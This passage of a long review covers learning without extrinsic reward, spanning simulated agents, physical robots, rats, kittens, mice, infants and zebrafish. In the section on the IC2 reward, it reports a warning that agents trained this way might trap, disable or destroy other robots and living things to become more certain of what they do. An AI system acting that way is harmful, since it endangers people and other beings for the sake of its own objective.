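The preference changed with experience. After another 20,000 random steps with the sticker at position 3, the agent no longer consistently reached for a sticker there, but it still reached for one at position 1. The agent's world model was perfect from the start, so it had nothing to learn from touching the sticker, and a reward for information gain would not have produced this behaviour.

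The perfect model was built in, but a more realistic version of the agent learned its model with the same kind of network as Dreamer. It moved its right hand in three ways and felt touch on a grid of 80 × 30 sensors. After 2,000 episodes, it reached for stickers and held its hand on them until they came off. Removal was easy because a sticker disappeared after ten consecutive steps of contact.

The researchers also influenced what this agent considered normal. Half of its episodes included a sticker, but they chose the self-prior's data so that only about 5% of it included one. They never specified reaching as a goal, but they did make the sticker unusual. Kim and colleagues explain that the learning method ignored the order of events, so it couldn't reproduce the gradual change in the simpler experiment.

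Familiarity is also a questionable guide to what is good. An agent that has often fallen over might come to prefer lying on the floor, and acting on that preference would make lying there even more familiar. Kim and colleagues intend the self-prior to work alongside the search for information and fixed preferences, such as one for a charged battery. They turned off the fixed preferences in these experiments, so it is unclear how the agent would handle a conflict between those preferences and the self-prior.

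### Controlling what is out of sight

Agents that minimise surprise sometimes hide in dark rooms. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a simulated world with an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself and could permanently stop a particle by tagging it. An agent that preferred familiar observations often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

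*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* argues that an agent can make the hidden state of the world less variable by making its sensations less variable. Rhinehart and colleagues object that such arguments assume a one-to-one relationship between states and observations. In the empty room, the agent's observations hardly change while the particles next door keep moving.

Their method, intrinsic control via information capture (IC2), therefore applies to the agent's beliefs about the world, including the parts it can't see. A world model produces a belief q over hidden states at each step, and q̄ is the average belief so far in the episode. They compared several rewards. Suppose a cat lives in the robot's flat, which has four rooms. The table shows what three of the rewards come to, in bits per step, once the average has settled:

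| Reward | Cat shut in the kitchen | Robot follows the roaming cat | Robot never looks for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty: E[log q] | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Niche creation: E[log q̄] | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| IC2: −KL[q ‖ q̄] | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The certainty objective is met if the robot always knows where the cat is, while niche creation also requires the cat to stay in one place. The IC2 reward would be equally high for a robot that never learned anything about the cat. But once the robot has seen the cat, looking away makes it less certain of the cat's location again, and that change lowers the reward.

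Agents using IC2 or a combination of niche creation and information gain controlled their environments best. They found and stopped the particles, caught a bouncing box in a 3D room and shot approaching monsters in a game based on *Doom*. An agent rewarded only for information gain watched moving objects without stopping them. In the game, it kept a nearby monster in the middle of its view because the monster's movements were hard to predict.

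These agents also needed help to discover that there was something to control. An agent that has never seen a particle has no reason to look for one, so Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploration policy that went where the world model was unreliable. They used its data to train the world model, but not the policy that controlled the environment. They also chose environments where the agent had an effective way to stop or remove whatever moved.

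The same reward could be dangerous outside a simulation. The robot in the flat, for example, would earn the highest possible reward by shutting the cat in the kitchen. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots trained this way might trap or disable one another to become more certain about what the others will do. They might also trap or destroy living things, unless cooperating with them reduced uncertainty more.

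## Experiments with physical robots

A real robot has to carry out every attempt physically, so it cannot fail a million times overnight as a simulated one can. It may also drop objects out of reach or break its own parts. In most physical experiments, people have therefore helped by defining success, putting the robot back in place or steering it while it records data.

An experiment can prove different things depending on who chose the robot's actions. A robot that chooses its own actions, even at random, collects data through its own exploration. When a person steers the robot, the data reflect that person's goals, even if they contain no reward. Internet video contains no record of a robot's actions.

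### Grasping by trial and error

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, had a two-armed Baxter robot make about 50,000 attempts to pick up objects from a cluttered table, which took 700 hours. At first the robot chose a random angle and a random point in an area where its camera detected objects. It closed its gripper and lifted, and the gripper's force sensor detected whether it was holding something, so nobody had to label the attempts. Only 8% of the random grasps succeeded. The researchers then trained a network on the results to predict which grasps would work. When this network chose the grasps, the success rate rose to 38%. In the final tests, the robot lifted unfamiliar objects in 66% of tries and familiar ones in 73%.

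Some of this success came from human labels, because the network's first layers were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. With this pretraining, the network predicted the outcome of a grasp with 76.9% accuracy in a test where guessing would be right half the time. With random initial weights, it reached 64.6%, hardly better than the 62.1% of a hand-written rule at its best settings.

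In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used 6 to 14 robot arms at a time to make about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. About half of the attempts were random, and the latest version of the network chose the rest. An attempt counted as a success if the closed fingers were still more than 1 cm apart. This test missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and took another photograph. If the two pictures differed, it had picked something up. People only swapped the objects and switched the system on.

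The trained network predicted whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp, and the robot corrected its course two to five times a second. When emptying a bin of unfamiliar objects, the robot failed on 17.5% of its first 30 attempts, compared with 50.8% for a hand-designed system and 72.5% for random grasps. The hand-designed system was at a disadvantage because its depth camera, about a metre away, couldn't resolve small, flat objects. The learned system needed a lot of data. Trained on only the first eighth of the data, it failed 47.5% of the time, and trained on the first half, it failed 25% of the time.

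These robots were not unsupervised agents by the definition in the first section, although they chose their own actions. People chose lifting an object as the goal and built a detector for it. The detector's output is an extrinsic reward, even though a machine calculates it. Levine and colleagues interpret their method as a form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful grasp.

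### Learning from random pokes

Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, removed the success detector. Their Baxter robot poked objects on a table more than 100,000 times in over 400 hours, or about once every 14 seconds. It chose a random point on an object, a random direction and a random length, and photographed the table before and after. The automatic label was the poke itself. An inverse model learned to recover the poke's location, angle and length from the two photographs, while a forward model learned to predict the features of the second photograph. Training minimised

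L_inverse + 0.1 · L_forward,

where each L is the error of one model. Pathak and colleagues later used the same combination to reward curiosity, but here it had no influence on which pokes the robot chose.

To test the robot, Agrawal and colleagues showed it a photograph of an object in a new position. The inverse model took the current image and the goal image and output the next poke. The robot repeated this up to ten times. It moved both familiar and unfamiliar objects much further than single pokes had moved objects in training. However, it couldn't get an object around an obstacle and pushed the obstacle along too, because it never planned more than one poke ahead. A hand-written method that poked the object towards its goal did about as well over long distances. The robot was better than this method at turning objects to the right angle, but Agrawal and colleagues call its performance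 at this unsatisfactory.

This robot fits the definition of an unsupervised agent because it learned before anyone gave it a goal. It explored a real tabletop in the simplest way, by poking at random. The pokes were informative because the researchers used a depth camera to aim them at objects, so the robot wasted little time on empty space. Random actions are much less useful when a task requires several steps in the right order. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, for example, random actions never put the lid on the box in 600,000 episodes.

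### Models of the robot's own body

A robot can also learn a self-model, which predicts where the parts of its body will be for any joint angles. Engineers usually supply this information in a design file, but the robot can instead learn it by comparing its joint sensor readings with camera images of itself. This works whether the robot, a script or a person picks the poses, as long as the poses are varied. Self-models are therefore evidence of what a robot can learn from its movements, but not of how well it chooses them.

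In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) built a self-model for a real six-joint arm without a design file. Its median error in predicting the position of the arm's end was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the standard model after calibration. A model can match the images well and still have the wrong joint axes, so the researchers also provided some measured positions of the arm's end. When the arm reached for targets, it relied on external markers to correct its position.

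A robot that shares a room with others must work out which body is its own. If its sensors register a bending elbow and one of the bodies in view bends an elbow at the same moment, that body is probably the robot's. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a humanoid identified itself among other bodies from such matches alone, then used the result to learn a three-dimensional model of its shape. The model predicts which space the body will occupy, but not forces, so it can't predict whether a movement will make the robot fall.

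Ordinary surroundings also make it harder for a robot to distinguish its own outline. An earlier method needed clean silhouettes of the robot against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested that method on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered scenes and added steps to remove noise and separate the robot from the background.

### Skills on four-legged robots

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a physical Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. For 5 hours, the robot's own policy chose its movements while DayDreamer, a version of Dreamer for physical robots, learned from them. A network compressed the joint angles and body height into two numbers, and each skill was a target for the average values of those two numbers. The researchers aimed for 512 distinct skills.

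The method is called unsupervised because nobody specified these two numbers by hand. But the robot was also rewarded for staying upright and, while upright, for moving forward, so it was not unsupervised in the sense used here. An earlier method, off-DADS, learned skills on real four-legged robots without extrinsic reward in 2020, but *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes those skills as relatively simple and the movements as flawed.

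Grillotti and colleagues then disabled some of the A1's joints or whole legs and let it try eight of its skills to find one that still worked. In three of five damage scenarios, it did better than a robot trained with DayDreamer to walk in a single way, based on two training runs of each method. The single-gait robot had no other skills to try, so the comparison shows the benefit of knowing several gaits, but not that a robot can learn them without reward, since both robots were trained with one.

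Most other groups train in simulation and then copy the policy to the robot. Cathomen and colleagues trained a policy for the ANYmal-D robot in 2,048 parallel simulations, using METRA for its position and DIAYN for its turning. The real robot walked, ducked, tilted and turned as a person selected the skills. The researchers had also penalized joint strain during training and added a "style" reward for a stable posture. In simulation, the robot's thighs made forbidden contacts in 4.04% of steps without the style reward and 0.03% with it.

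They then trained a second policy in simulation, with a task reward, to reach goals up to 15 metres away by choosing among the skills. It reached 79.7% of them. A policy that used a hand-tuned walking controller instead reached 87.1%, and one that controlled the joints directly reached 0.4%. With skills from METRA alone, the policy reached 30.0%, so using different methods for position and turning helped a great deal. Tasks with objects were harder for the simulated robot, which learned to push a box only by ramming it and, in a separate test, did not learn to avoid obstacles.

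In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills for the A1 in simulation, with penalties for collisions and abrupt movements. When one classifier received all the sensor readings, the reward rose quickly, but most skills were just different standing poses, and together they covered 22.2% of the range of speeds and tilts. Separate classifiers for speed, tilt and joints raised coverage to 58.7%. The best version with a single classifier, which left out the joints, reached 49.6%. The researchers also ran the skills on a real A1 but did not report measurements of how well the skills worked.

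Skill discovery can also help a robot explore while it learns to get past obstacles. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way and transferred it to a real four-legged robot, which leapt over a gap.

### Planning with video world models

V-JEPA 2 is a world model in the spirit of LeCun's proposal to learn by prediction and act by planning. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the features of missing parts. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict how a robot arm's actions change the features. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset in which people steered a Franka arm by remote control. This training data included both successes and failures, without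 labels to distinguish them.

To act, the robot needs a goal image. It then repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image as features, and call the goal's features z_g.
2. Draw 800 possible actions at random and predict the features ẑ that each would lead to.
3. Keep the actions with the smallest distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences, and draw new ones similar to them. Do this for ten rounds.
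4. Carry out the resulting action and take a new image.

Assran and colleagues tested this, without further training, in two labs that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to copy the actions in more than a million recorded robot trajectories and then those in all of Droid. Each figure in the table is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
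| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials, a success rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The large ones suggest that a model can make better use of such data by learning to predict consequences than by learning to copy actions. But both models learned from robots that people had steered, so the comparison doesn't show whether a robot could have collected equally useful data by itself.

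V-JEPA 2's training method needs only images, arm positions and actions, so it doesn't require a human operator. A robot moving at random could record all of these, but its data would contain few grasps. Even when Pinto and Gupta's robot aimed at objects, 92% of its random attempts to grasp them failed.

During the tests, people also gave V-JEPA 2 two intermediate images for picking and placing, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move. Planning took 16 seconds per action, or almost 5 minutes for the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action and never succeeded at picking and placing.

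Newer systems keep the general approach. *RoboJEPA* (2026) replaces the 62 hours with a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations, which makes it more dependent on human guidance. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains an action policy on V-JEPA features. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects. With a simulated arm, it succeeded in 86.1% of trials, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. The difference was largest for placing objects, where Slot-JEPA succeeded in 76.7% of trials and V-JEPA 2.1 in 0%.

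### Resets, wear and slow data collection

Physical robots need a way to continue after a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues put walls around their table, and Levine and colleagues used bins with sloped sides so that objects wouldn't get stuck in the corners. The A1 could keep walking after most mistakes, but people had to carry it back whenever it left its training area. These arrangements work for a small set of objects or an empty floor. A robot exploring a furnished room would need to undo many more kinds of change, such as a closed door or a spilled drink.

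Wear changes the consequences of a robot's actions. The fingers of Levine and colleagues' grippers wore down unevenly over the months, so the same movement no longer produced the same grip on every robot. Training on data from all the robots helped the network handle small differences between grippers, but the researchers didn't expect it to work with a very different one.

Unsupervised training also does not penalize a robot for dangerous movements. Grillotti and colleagues defined by hand which postures were safe, and trained the policy to keep to them. This protects the robot from falls that the designers anticipated, but also prevents it from learning skills such as rolling over.

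Poor touch sensing makes it hard to learn about contact. Levine and colleagues' grippers measured only how far the fingers had closed, and their loose grip often let objects slip. V-JEPA 2 received no touch signal, so it had to infer from the image whether the gripper was holding a box securely.

The slowest part of these experiments is usually the robot's movement. At 20 actions a second, the A1 collected about 360,000 steps in 5 hours. Cui and colleagues used 4,096 simulated robots, each taking 50 actions a second, which together collect as many steps in 1.8 seconds of simulated time. Choosing actions well can reduce how much data a real robot needs. In Pinto and Gupta's experiment, about 2,000 grasps chosen by the network improved its predictions more than an additional 20,000 random grasps did.

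## Evidence from animals and human infants

Animals need much less practice than the robots in the previous section, and some of what they learn seems to require no reward. It is hard to prove that they learn without reward, because a researcher can withhold food from an animal but can't remove its hunger, fear or curiosity. Researchers have to infer what an animal learned from its later behaviour or from recordings of its brain.

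### Rats that explored a maze before it contained food

*Tell me why* describes a 1930 experiment in which the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions. The first group found food at the end every day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved little. The third found nothing for ten days, then found food on the eleventh. After that, it caught up with the first group and even became faster. If rats learned only from food, the third group should have improved as slowly from day 11 as the first group had from day 1.

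Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' knowledge didn't show until they had a use for it. Tolman concluded that rats build a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. His opponents thought rats learn only which turn to make in response to the sights and smells at each junction.

A successor measure, the discounted count of future visits described in the first section, can explain the result without a full map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) uses a version with a separate count for each first action. Suppose an exploring rat has always reached the end box 5 steps after turning right at a junction and 20 steps after turning left, and has then stayed in the box. With γ = 0.9, the counts for the box are 0.9⁵ / 0.1 = 5.9 for turning right and 0.9²⁰ / 0.1 = 1.2 for turning left.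 When food worth 5 points appears in the box, turning right is worth 29.5 and turning left is worth 6.1. The rat can now choose correctly, although it has never found food after turning right at that junction.

However, the rats did get some reward during their first ten days. *Tell me why* attributes the second group's slight improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze, and the third group also got out every day. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found several persistent errors, including the claims that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories can't explain the results.

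A later experiment by Karn and Munn, which Menezes and colleagues recount, helps to judge how much it matters where rats leave the maze. One group explored a maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for as long, but the researchers removed these rats from wherever they were. Once there was food, the first group learned fastest, followed by the second group and then by rats that had never explored. So exploration helps even if the exit doesn't mark the goal, but some of the benefit in Tolman's design probably came from where the trials ended. Simulated agents can similarly pick up information about a task from the end of an episode.

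Menezes and colleagues reproduced this advantage in simulations with 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had explored at random or not at all. But to represent the time that real rats spent shut in the goal box, the researchers made the first group repeatedly replay staying at the goal. This replay raises the goal's count, so they built part of the advantage into the simulations.

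Unrewarded experience can also slow later learning. Rats that had got used to a platform in the wrong place in a water tank at first took longer to find the hidden platform in the right place than rats new to the tank, but they soon did better than the new rats. *Human latent inhibition* describes an explanation from the time of the early maze studies, that animals learn responses while exploring, which help or hinder them depending on whether the responses fit the later task. Lubow and Moore tested this by repeatedly presenting animals with a single stimulus that led to nothing. They expected the animals to be slower to learn later that the stimulus predicted something important, an effect now known as latent inhibition.

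Evidence for a full map is weaker than evidence for latent learning. In the 1940s, Tolman and colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a long path with several right-angled turns, then blocked the path and offered new ones. When rats chose a direct path, they took this as a sign that the rats had a map. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have found the shortcut by heading for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the experiment replicates poorly and provides little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

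### The active and the passive kitten

Tolman's rats both moved and saw the maze, so his results can't separate the effects of acting from those of looking. Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate them in 1963 by raising ten pairs of kittens in the dark and putting each pair in a lit carousel for a few hours a day. One kitten could walk around, pulling the other along in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things.

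The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when a surface approached, to blink at an approaching object and to avoid an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The passive kittens did none of this reliably. Held and Hein concluded that a kitten has to see the consequences of its own movements before it can use vision to guide them.

However, the passive kittens' experience was misleading as well as incomplete, because they could move their heads and legs but their steps had no effect on where the gondola went. They may have learned that vision was useless for controlling movement, or simply stopped paying attention. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to perceive depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. This suggests that attention can produce some of the learning that Held and Hein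 attributed to self-movement. The passive kittens in the original experiment also recovered after about two days of walking freely in a lit room, so they quickly learned whatever they had missed.

### Mice that ran past pictures without a reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for latent learning directly in the brain. Mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed natural textures such as leaves or circles. In the task group, water was available in only one of two corridors, which the mice could tell apart by texture. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation mainly in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods but never received water there.

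The researchers recorded 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at a time and measured how well each one distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂) / 2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in each corridor and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron with averages of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 has a d′ of 0.5. The researchers counted neurons as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

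After training, selective neurons had become more common in the medial visual areas, next to the primary visual cortex, in both the four task mice and the nine unrewarded ones. This didn't happen in three mice that had run past simple gratings, so the cause wasn't just getting used to the apparatus. Later, the task mice learned to stop licking in a second leaf corridor that never provided water. Neurons that distinguished the two leaf patterns became more common in the medial areas of both groups, even though the unrewarded mice got nothing for telling the patterns apart.

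Running moved every corridor forward in the same way, so distinguishing leaves from circles would have done little to help an inverse model predict the mouse's movements. The result therefore looks more like learning to predict or summarise images than learning only what an animal can control.

In the task mice only, some neurons in the anterior visual areas became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water arrived. In a new leaf corridor, these neurons were more active when the mouse licked, a sign that it expected water. This activity looks like a prediction of reward. Without water rewards, mice could therefore learn what the corridors looked like, but not which ones led to water.

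To test whether the unrewarded learning was useful, Zhong and colleagues trained three new groups of mice on a simpler version of the task. Eleven mice had first spent ten days running past the textures they would later have to distinguish, seven had run past gratings, and five had done neither. All then trained for five days, and on the first they got water without having to lick. When they first had to lick for it, the mice that knew the textures could already distinguish the corridors that day, and the other two groups couldn't. One mouse that knew the textures began by licking in both corridors and stopped licking in the wrong one after about ten trials.

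By the fifth day, all three groups discriminated well, so the unrewarded experience helped the mice learn faster but did not improve their eventual performance. Ten days of running saved only a few days of training. As with the pretrained agents in Craftax, the running would save time overall only if it helped with several tasks.

These mice also had very little control over what they saw. The corridor moved at 60 cm per second whenever they ran faster than 6 cm per second, and otherwise stood still. They couldn't turn round, approach something interesting or choose the next corridor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mice learn from exposure, but only weak evidence that they learn from the consequences of their actions.

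Sensory exposure can help an animal learn even when it takes no action. Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024), in *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound rose or fell in pitch. Some of the mice also heard about 3,600 such sounds a day in their home cages, either before training or between training sessions. Both schedules helped them reach 70% correct sooner than mice that heard the sounds only in training. After three more weeks of practice, the groups performed equally well. The main comparison includes only the faster learners in each group, whom the researchers identified from the results. The slower learners showed a similar trend, but it wasn't statistically significant.

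Schmid and colleagues then looked for artificial neural networks that behaved the same way. A single-layer network gained nothing from exposure. The networks that best matched the mice learned from unlabelled sounds in their early layers and from feedback in their later layers. This resembles unsupervised pretraining followed by practice on a task, though neither the mice nor the networks chose what to hear.

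### Infants who can move a mobile

Experiments with human infants come closer to testing the consequences of action. In the 1960s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier wanted to keep her six-week-old son occupied, so she tied a silk belt from his foot to the mobile above him, and he soon kicked more. *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) traces how this became a standard experiment. For the first 3 minutes, the infant wears a ribbon around the ankle that is not connected to the mobile. The researcher then connects it for 9 minutes, during which harder kicks move the mobile more, and disconnects it for the final 3 minutes.

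In the early experiments, infants of two or three months, with one leg tied to a mobile by a ribbon, doubled or tripled their kicking within minutes. Three-month-olds still remembered the mobile a week later. When researchers moved the ribbon to the other leg, infants began to kick more with that leg and less with the first. General excitement can't explain this switch, so it counts against the interpretation of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had seen his son move toys in the same way and took it as an expression of joy.

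As infants grow, they get better at identifying which limb moves a mobile. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which the mobile was connected to one arm. Two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more.

In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) studied 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan to find out how much earlier practice this learning requires. Families there keep infants of this age in a gahvora, a cradle that binds the limbs, torso and head, for 18 to 22 hours a day. When the researchers connected one of the infants' legs to the mobile, the infants began to kick more, and they kicked more with that leg than with the free one. If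 they had only been warming up after leaving the cradle, both legs should have become equally active.

Karasik and colleagues conclude that infants don't need months of free kicking to learn such a relationship. However, only 14 of the 26 infants met the usual criterion of kicking at least 1.5 times as often as at the start, compared with 80–90% in North American samples. The criterion is harder to meet for infants who already kick a lot, and those who had been out of the cradle for longer did kick more at the start. But the study had no comparison group of infants raised without a gahvora, so its results don't establish whether the cradle slows learning. The infants had also had some practice. They had two to six free hours a day, or 180 to 540 hours over three months, although they spent part of that time feeding, bathing or being held.

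Results from laboratories are less consistent than those from infants' homes. In *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) found that some laboratory studies lost up to 74% of their participants because the infants cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or became drowsy. If the infants who stay enjoy the mobile more or learn faster than those who leave, the results exaggerate what a typical infant can do.

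In an earlier study by the same group, 104 infants aged four to eight months could move a cartoon face on a screen by moving one arm. A control group saw the face move equally often, but not because of their own movements. Total arm activity didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but it rose faster in the infants who could move the face, and they moved the connected arm more than the other. In their 2021 experiment, the researchers replaced the screen with bracelets that lit up and made sounds when an infant moved one arm sharply enough. Those infants responded to the link between movement and effect within the first minute. How easily infants learn may therefore depend on whether the effect is sudden, close to them and in the same place as the movement.

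### Whether infants learn cause and effect or only repeat what pays

Researchers chose a mobile because infants like watching it move, so the movement may reward kicking even though nobody gives the infant food or praise. Rovee-Collier herself described the experiment as conditioning with a reward proportional to the infant's effort. Whether this counts as learning without reward depends partly on where reward comes from, which is disputed, as the first section explains.

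Even a very simple learner would kick more when its kicks move the mobile. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues in which an artificial agent with no model of causes and effects showed the same rise in movement as infants. Suppose an infant has a 0.1 chance of kicking each second, and each kick that moves the mobile raises this chance by a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5. After ten such kicks the chance is 0.36, so the infant goes from 6 kicks a minute to about 22. If the learner stores a separate chance of kicking for each leg, it will also favour the connected leg, and switch legs when the ribbon is moved to the other one. The switch therefore rules out joy as an explanation, but simple reinforcement could still account for it.

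Some researchers reply that behaviour after disconnection is more informative. In the example, each kick that fails to move the mobile would make another kick less likely, so kicking would decline from the first failure. An infant who expected the mobile to move might instead kick harder for a while to test the connection before giving up. Psychologists call this temporary rise an extinction burst.

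So far, infants' behaviour after disconnection supports this reply only weakly. Among the infants in Tajikistan who had been out of the cradle for at least ten minutes, kicking declined after disconnection. Among those who had just left it, kicking kept rising, which could be a burst or continued warming up. Both groups became much more distressed when the mobile was disconnected. Karasik and colleagues interpret this as a violated expectation and argue that tiredness would have built up gradually. But the infants may also have been upset at losing an entertaining sight, which could be tested with a mobile that moves by itself and then stops.

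Diprossimo and colleagues tested 30 infants aged five to six months with a toy monkey that repeated their sounds. The infants vocalised more and more during the three minutes the toy was switched on. When it stopped responding, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. Another 24 infants had become too upset to finish. Even a clear initial rise would be inconclusive, because rats and pigeons also sometimes respond more at first when food stops coming.

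In a stricter test, experimenters teach an infant two actions with different outcomes, then make one outcome more attractive. An infant who knows which action produces which outcome should switch to the one that produces the more attractive outcome. Jacquey and colleagues report that children under two don't switch, even though ten-month-olds anticipate the video that follows a button press. Infants can apparently predict a consequence well before they can choose an action to bring it about. Tolman's rats passed a similar test when food appeared at the end of the maze, but they were choosing among places to walk to, which may be easier for an animal than choosing between two arbitrary actions.

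### Artificial newborns, virtual zebrafish and neurons in a dish

Computer models can help determine which learning rules are sufficient for an animal's behaviour. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, raised simulated birds together in a white chamber. Each bird saw through a camera on its head and earned reward for prediction error, measured with much the same forward and inverse models that Pathak and colleagues used. The birds spread out at first but later sought one another's company. Birds that moved at random stayed dispersed.

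Lee and colleagues had expected this because other birds were the least predictable things in the chamber. The birds stayed together for the same reason that a curious robot stays in front of a television. Real chicks probably do not form groups this way, since they also imprint on a familiar box or ball that hardly surprises them. Curiosity was also not the only influence on the artificial birds' behaviour. The researchers limited learning to a critical period, as happens when young animals form social preferences, and penalised movement, with a penalty ten times as large for backward steps as for forward ones.

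Larval zebrafish are a closer comparison because researchers can record activity across most of a fish's brain while disconnecting its actions from their consequences. Normally the scene moves past a fish when it swims. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues held fish in place and stopped a virtual scene from responding to their swimming. The fish swam harder, then gave up for a while, then tried again. Glial cells, which support neurons, accumulated evidence that swimming had failed and then suppressed further attempts.

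In 2025, Reece Keller, Aran Nayebi and colleagues built a virtual zebrafish that, like real fish, alternated between swimming and passivity without extrinsic reward. It first learned a model of a world in which swimming worked normally, and kept a frozen copy. Its intrinsic reward then depended on how its current model diverged from the frozen one. The agent's internal activity predicted recordings from the neurons and glial cells of real fish, even though it had not been trained on such recordings. This makes the proposed reward a plausible account of the fish's behaviour, but other rewards might fit equally well. The researchers also chose what the frozen model would contain. In a real fish, the expectation that swimming works could come from early experience or from evolution.

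The cultured neurons that learned to play Pong received more explicit feedback. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported growing about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses signalled where the ball was, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a brief, regular stimulus after a hit and several seconds of irregular pulses after a miss. The researchers based this feedback on the theory that cells change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, as in Friston's free-energy account. Rallies became longer within 20-minute sessions, but not when the researchers left out the feedback.

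The cells' only information about the game came from the consequences of their activity, but people had decided that hitting the ball was good and programmed the feedback accordingly. This feedback is an extrinsic reward by the definition in the first section, even though it consists of electrical pulses and not a score. A simpler possible explanation than the avoidance of surprise is that irregular pulses disrupt whatever pattern of activity led to a miss, while patterns that lead to hits survive. The experiment therefore shows that neurons can adapt to feedback about success, but not that they would find a goal without it.

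### What evolution had already supplied

None of these animals started from nothing. Zhong and colleagues recorded from two mice raised in complete darkness and saw no difference between them and normal mice. Two animals are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a mouse's visual system needs little visual experience before it can begin to learn about leaves and circles. Some learning also happens before birth. Karasik and colleagues cite experiments in which fetuses adapted their movements to the consequences, and suspect that the infants in Tajikistan had acquired the foundations of motor learning in the womb.

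Evolution also supplies preferences, which a world model alone doesn't provide. In the experiments in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learned the layout of a new arena by exploring it, without any threat to motivate them. When they were first threatened there, they tended to take the shortest route to a shelter in the arena. But they didn't have to learn that a short escape is better than a long one, presumably because natural selection had already favoured mice that preferred short escapes.

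Animals also learn faster when a task resembles the ones their ancestors faced. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let mice explore a branching maze that contained a reward. After finding the reward only ten times, a mouse could make a series of turns equivalent to picking one option out of 1,024. The researchers calculate that this is about 1,000 times as fast as mice learn in standard two-choice laboratory tasks.

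The mice in both kinds of experiment have the same sort of brain, so a general talent for learning can't explain the difference. Free exploration probably explains part of it. Evolution may also have prepared mice to learn branching paths, since their ancestors lived in burrows and tunnels. Singh and colleagues' search through 54,000 reward functions did something similar on a small scale by selecting agents for how well they learned to find food. A count of a mouse's steps in the maze leaves out the generations of selection that made those steps so informative, so the mouse's ten rewards aren't directly comparable with the millions of steps a simulated agent needs when it starts from random weights.

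## Language-model agents that learn from the results of their own actions

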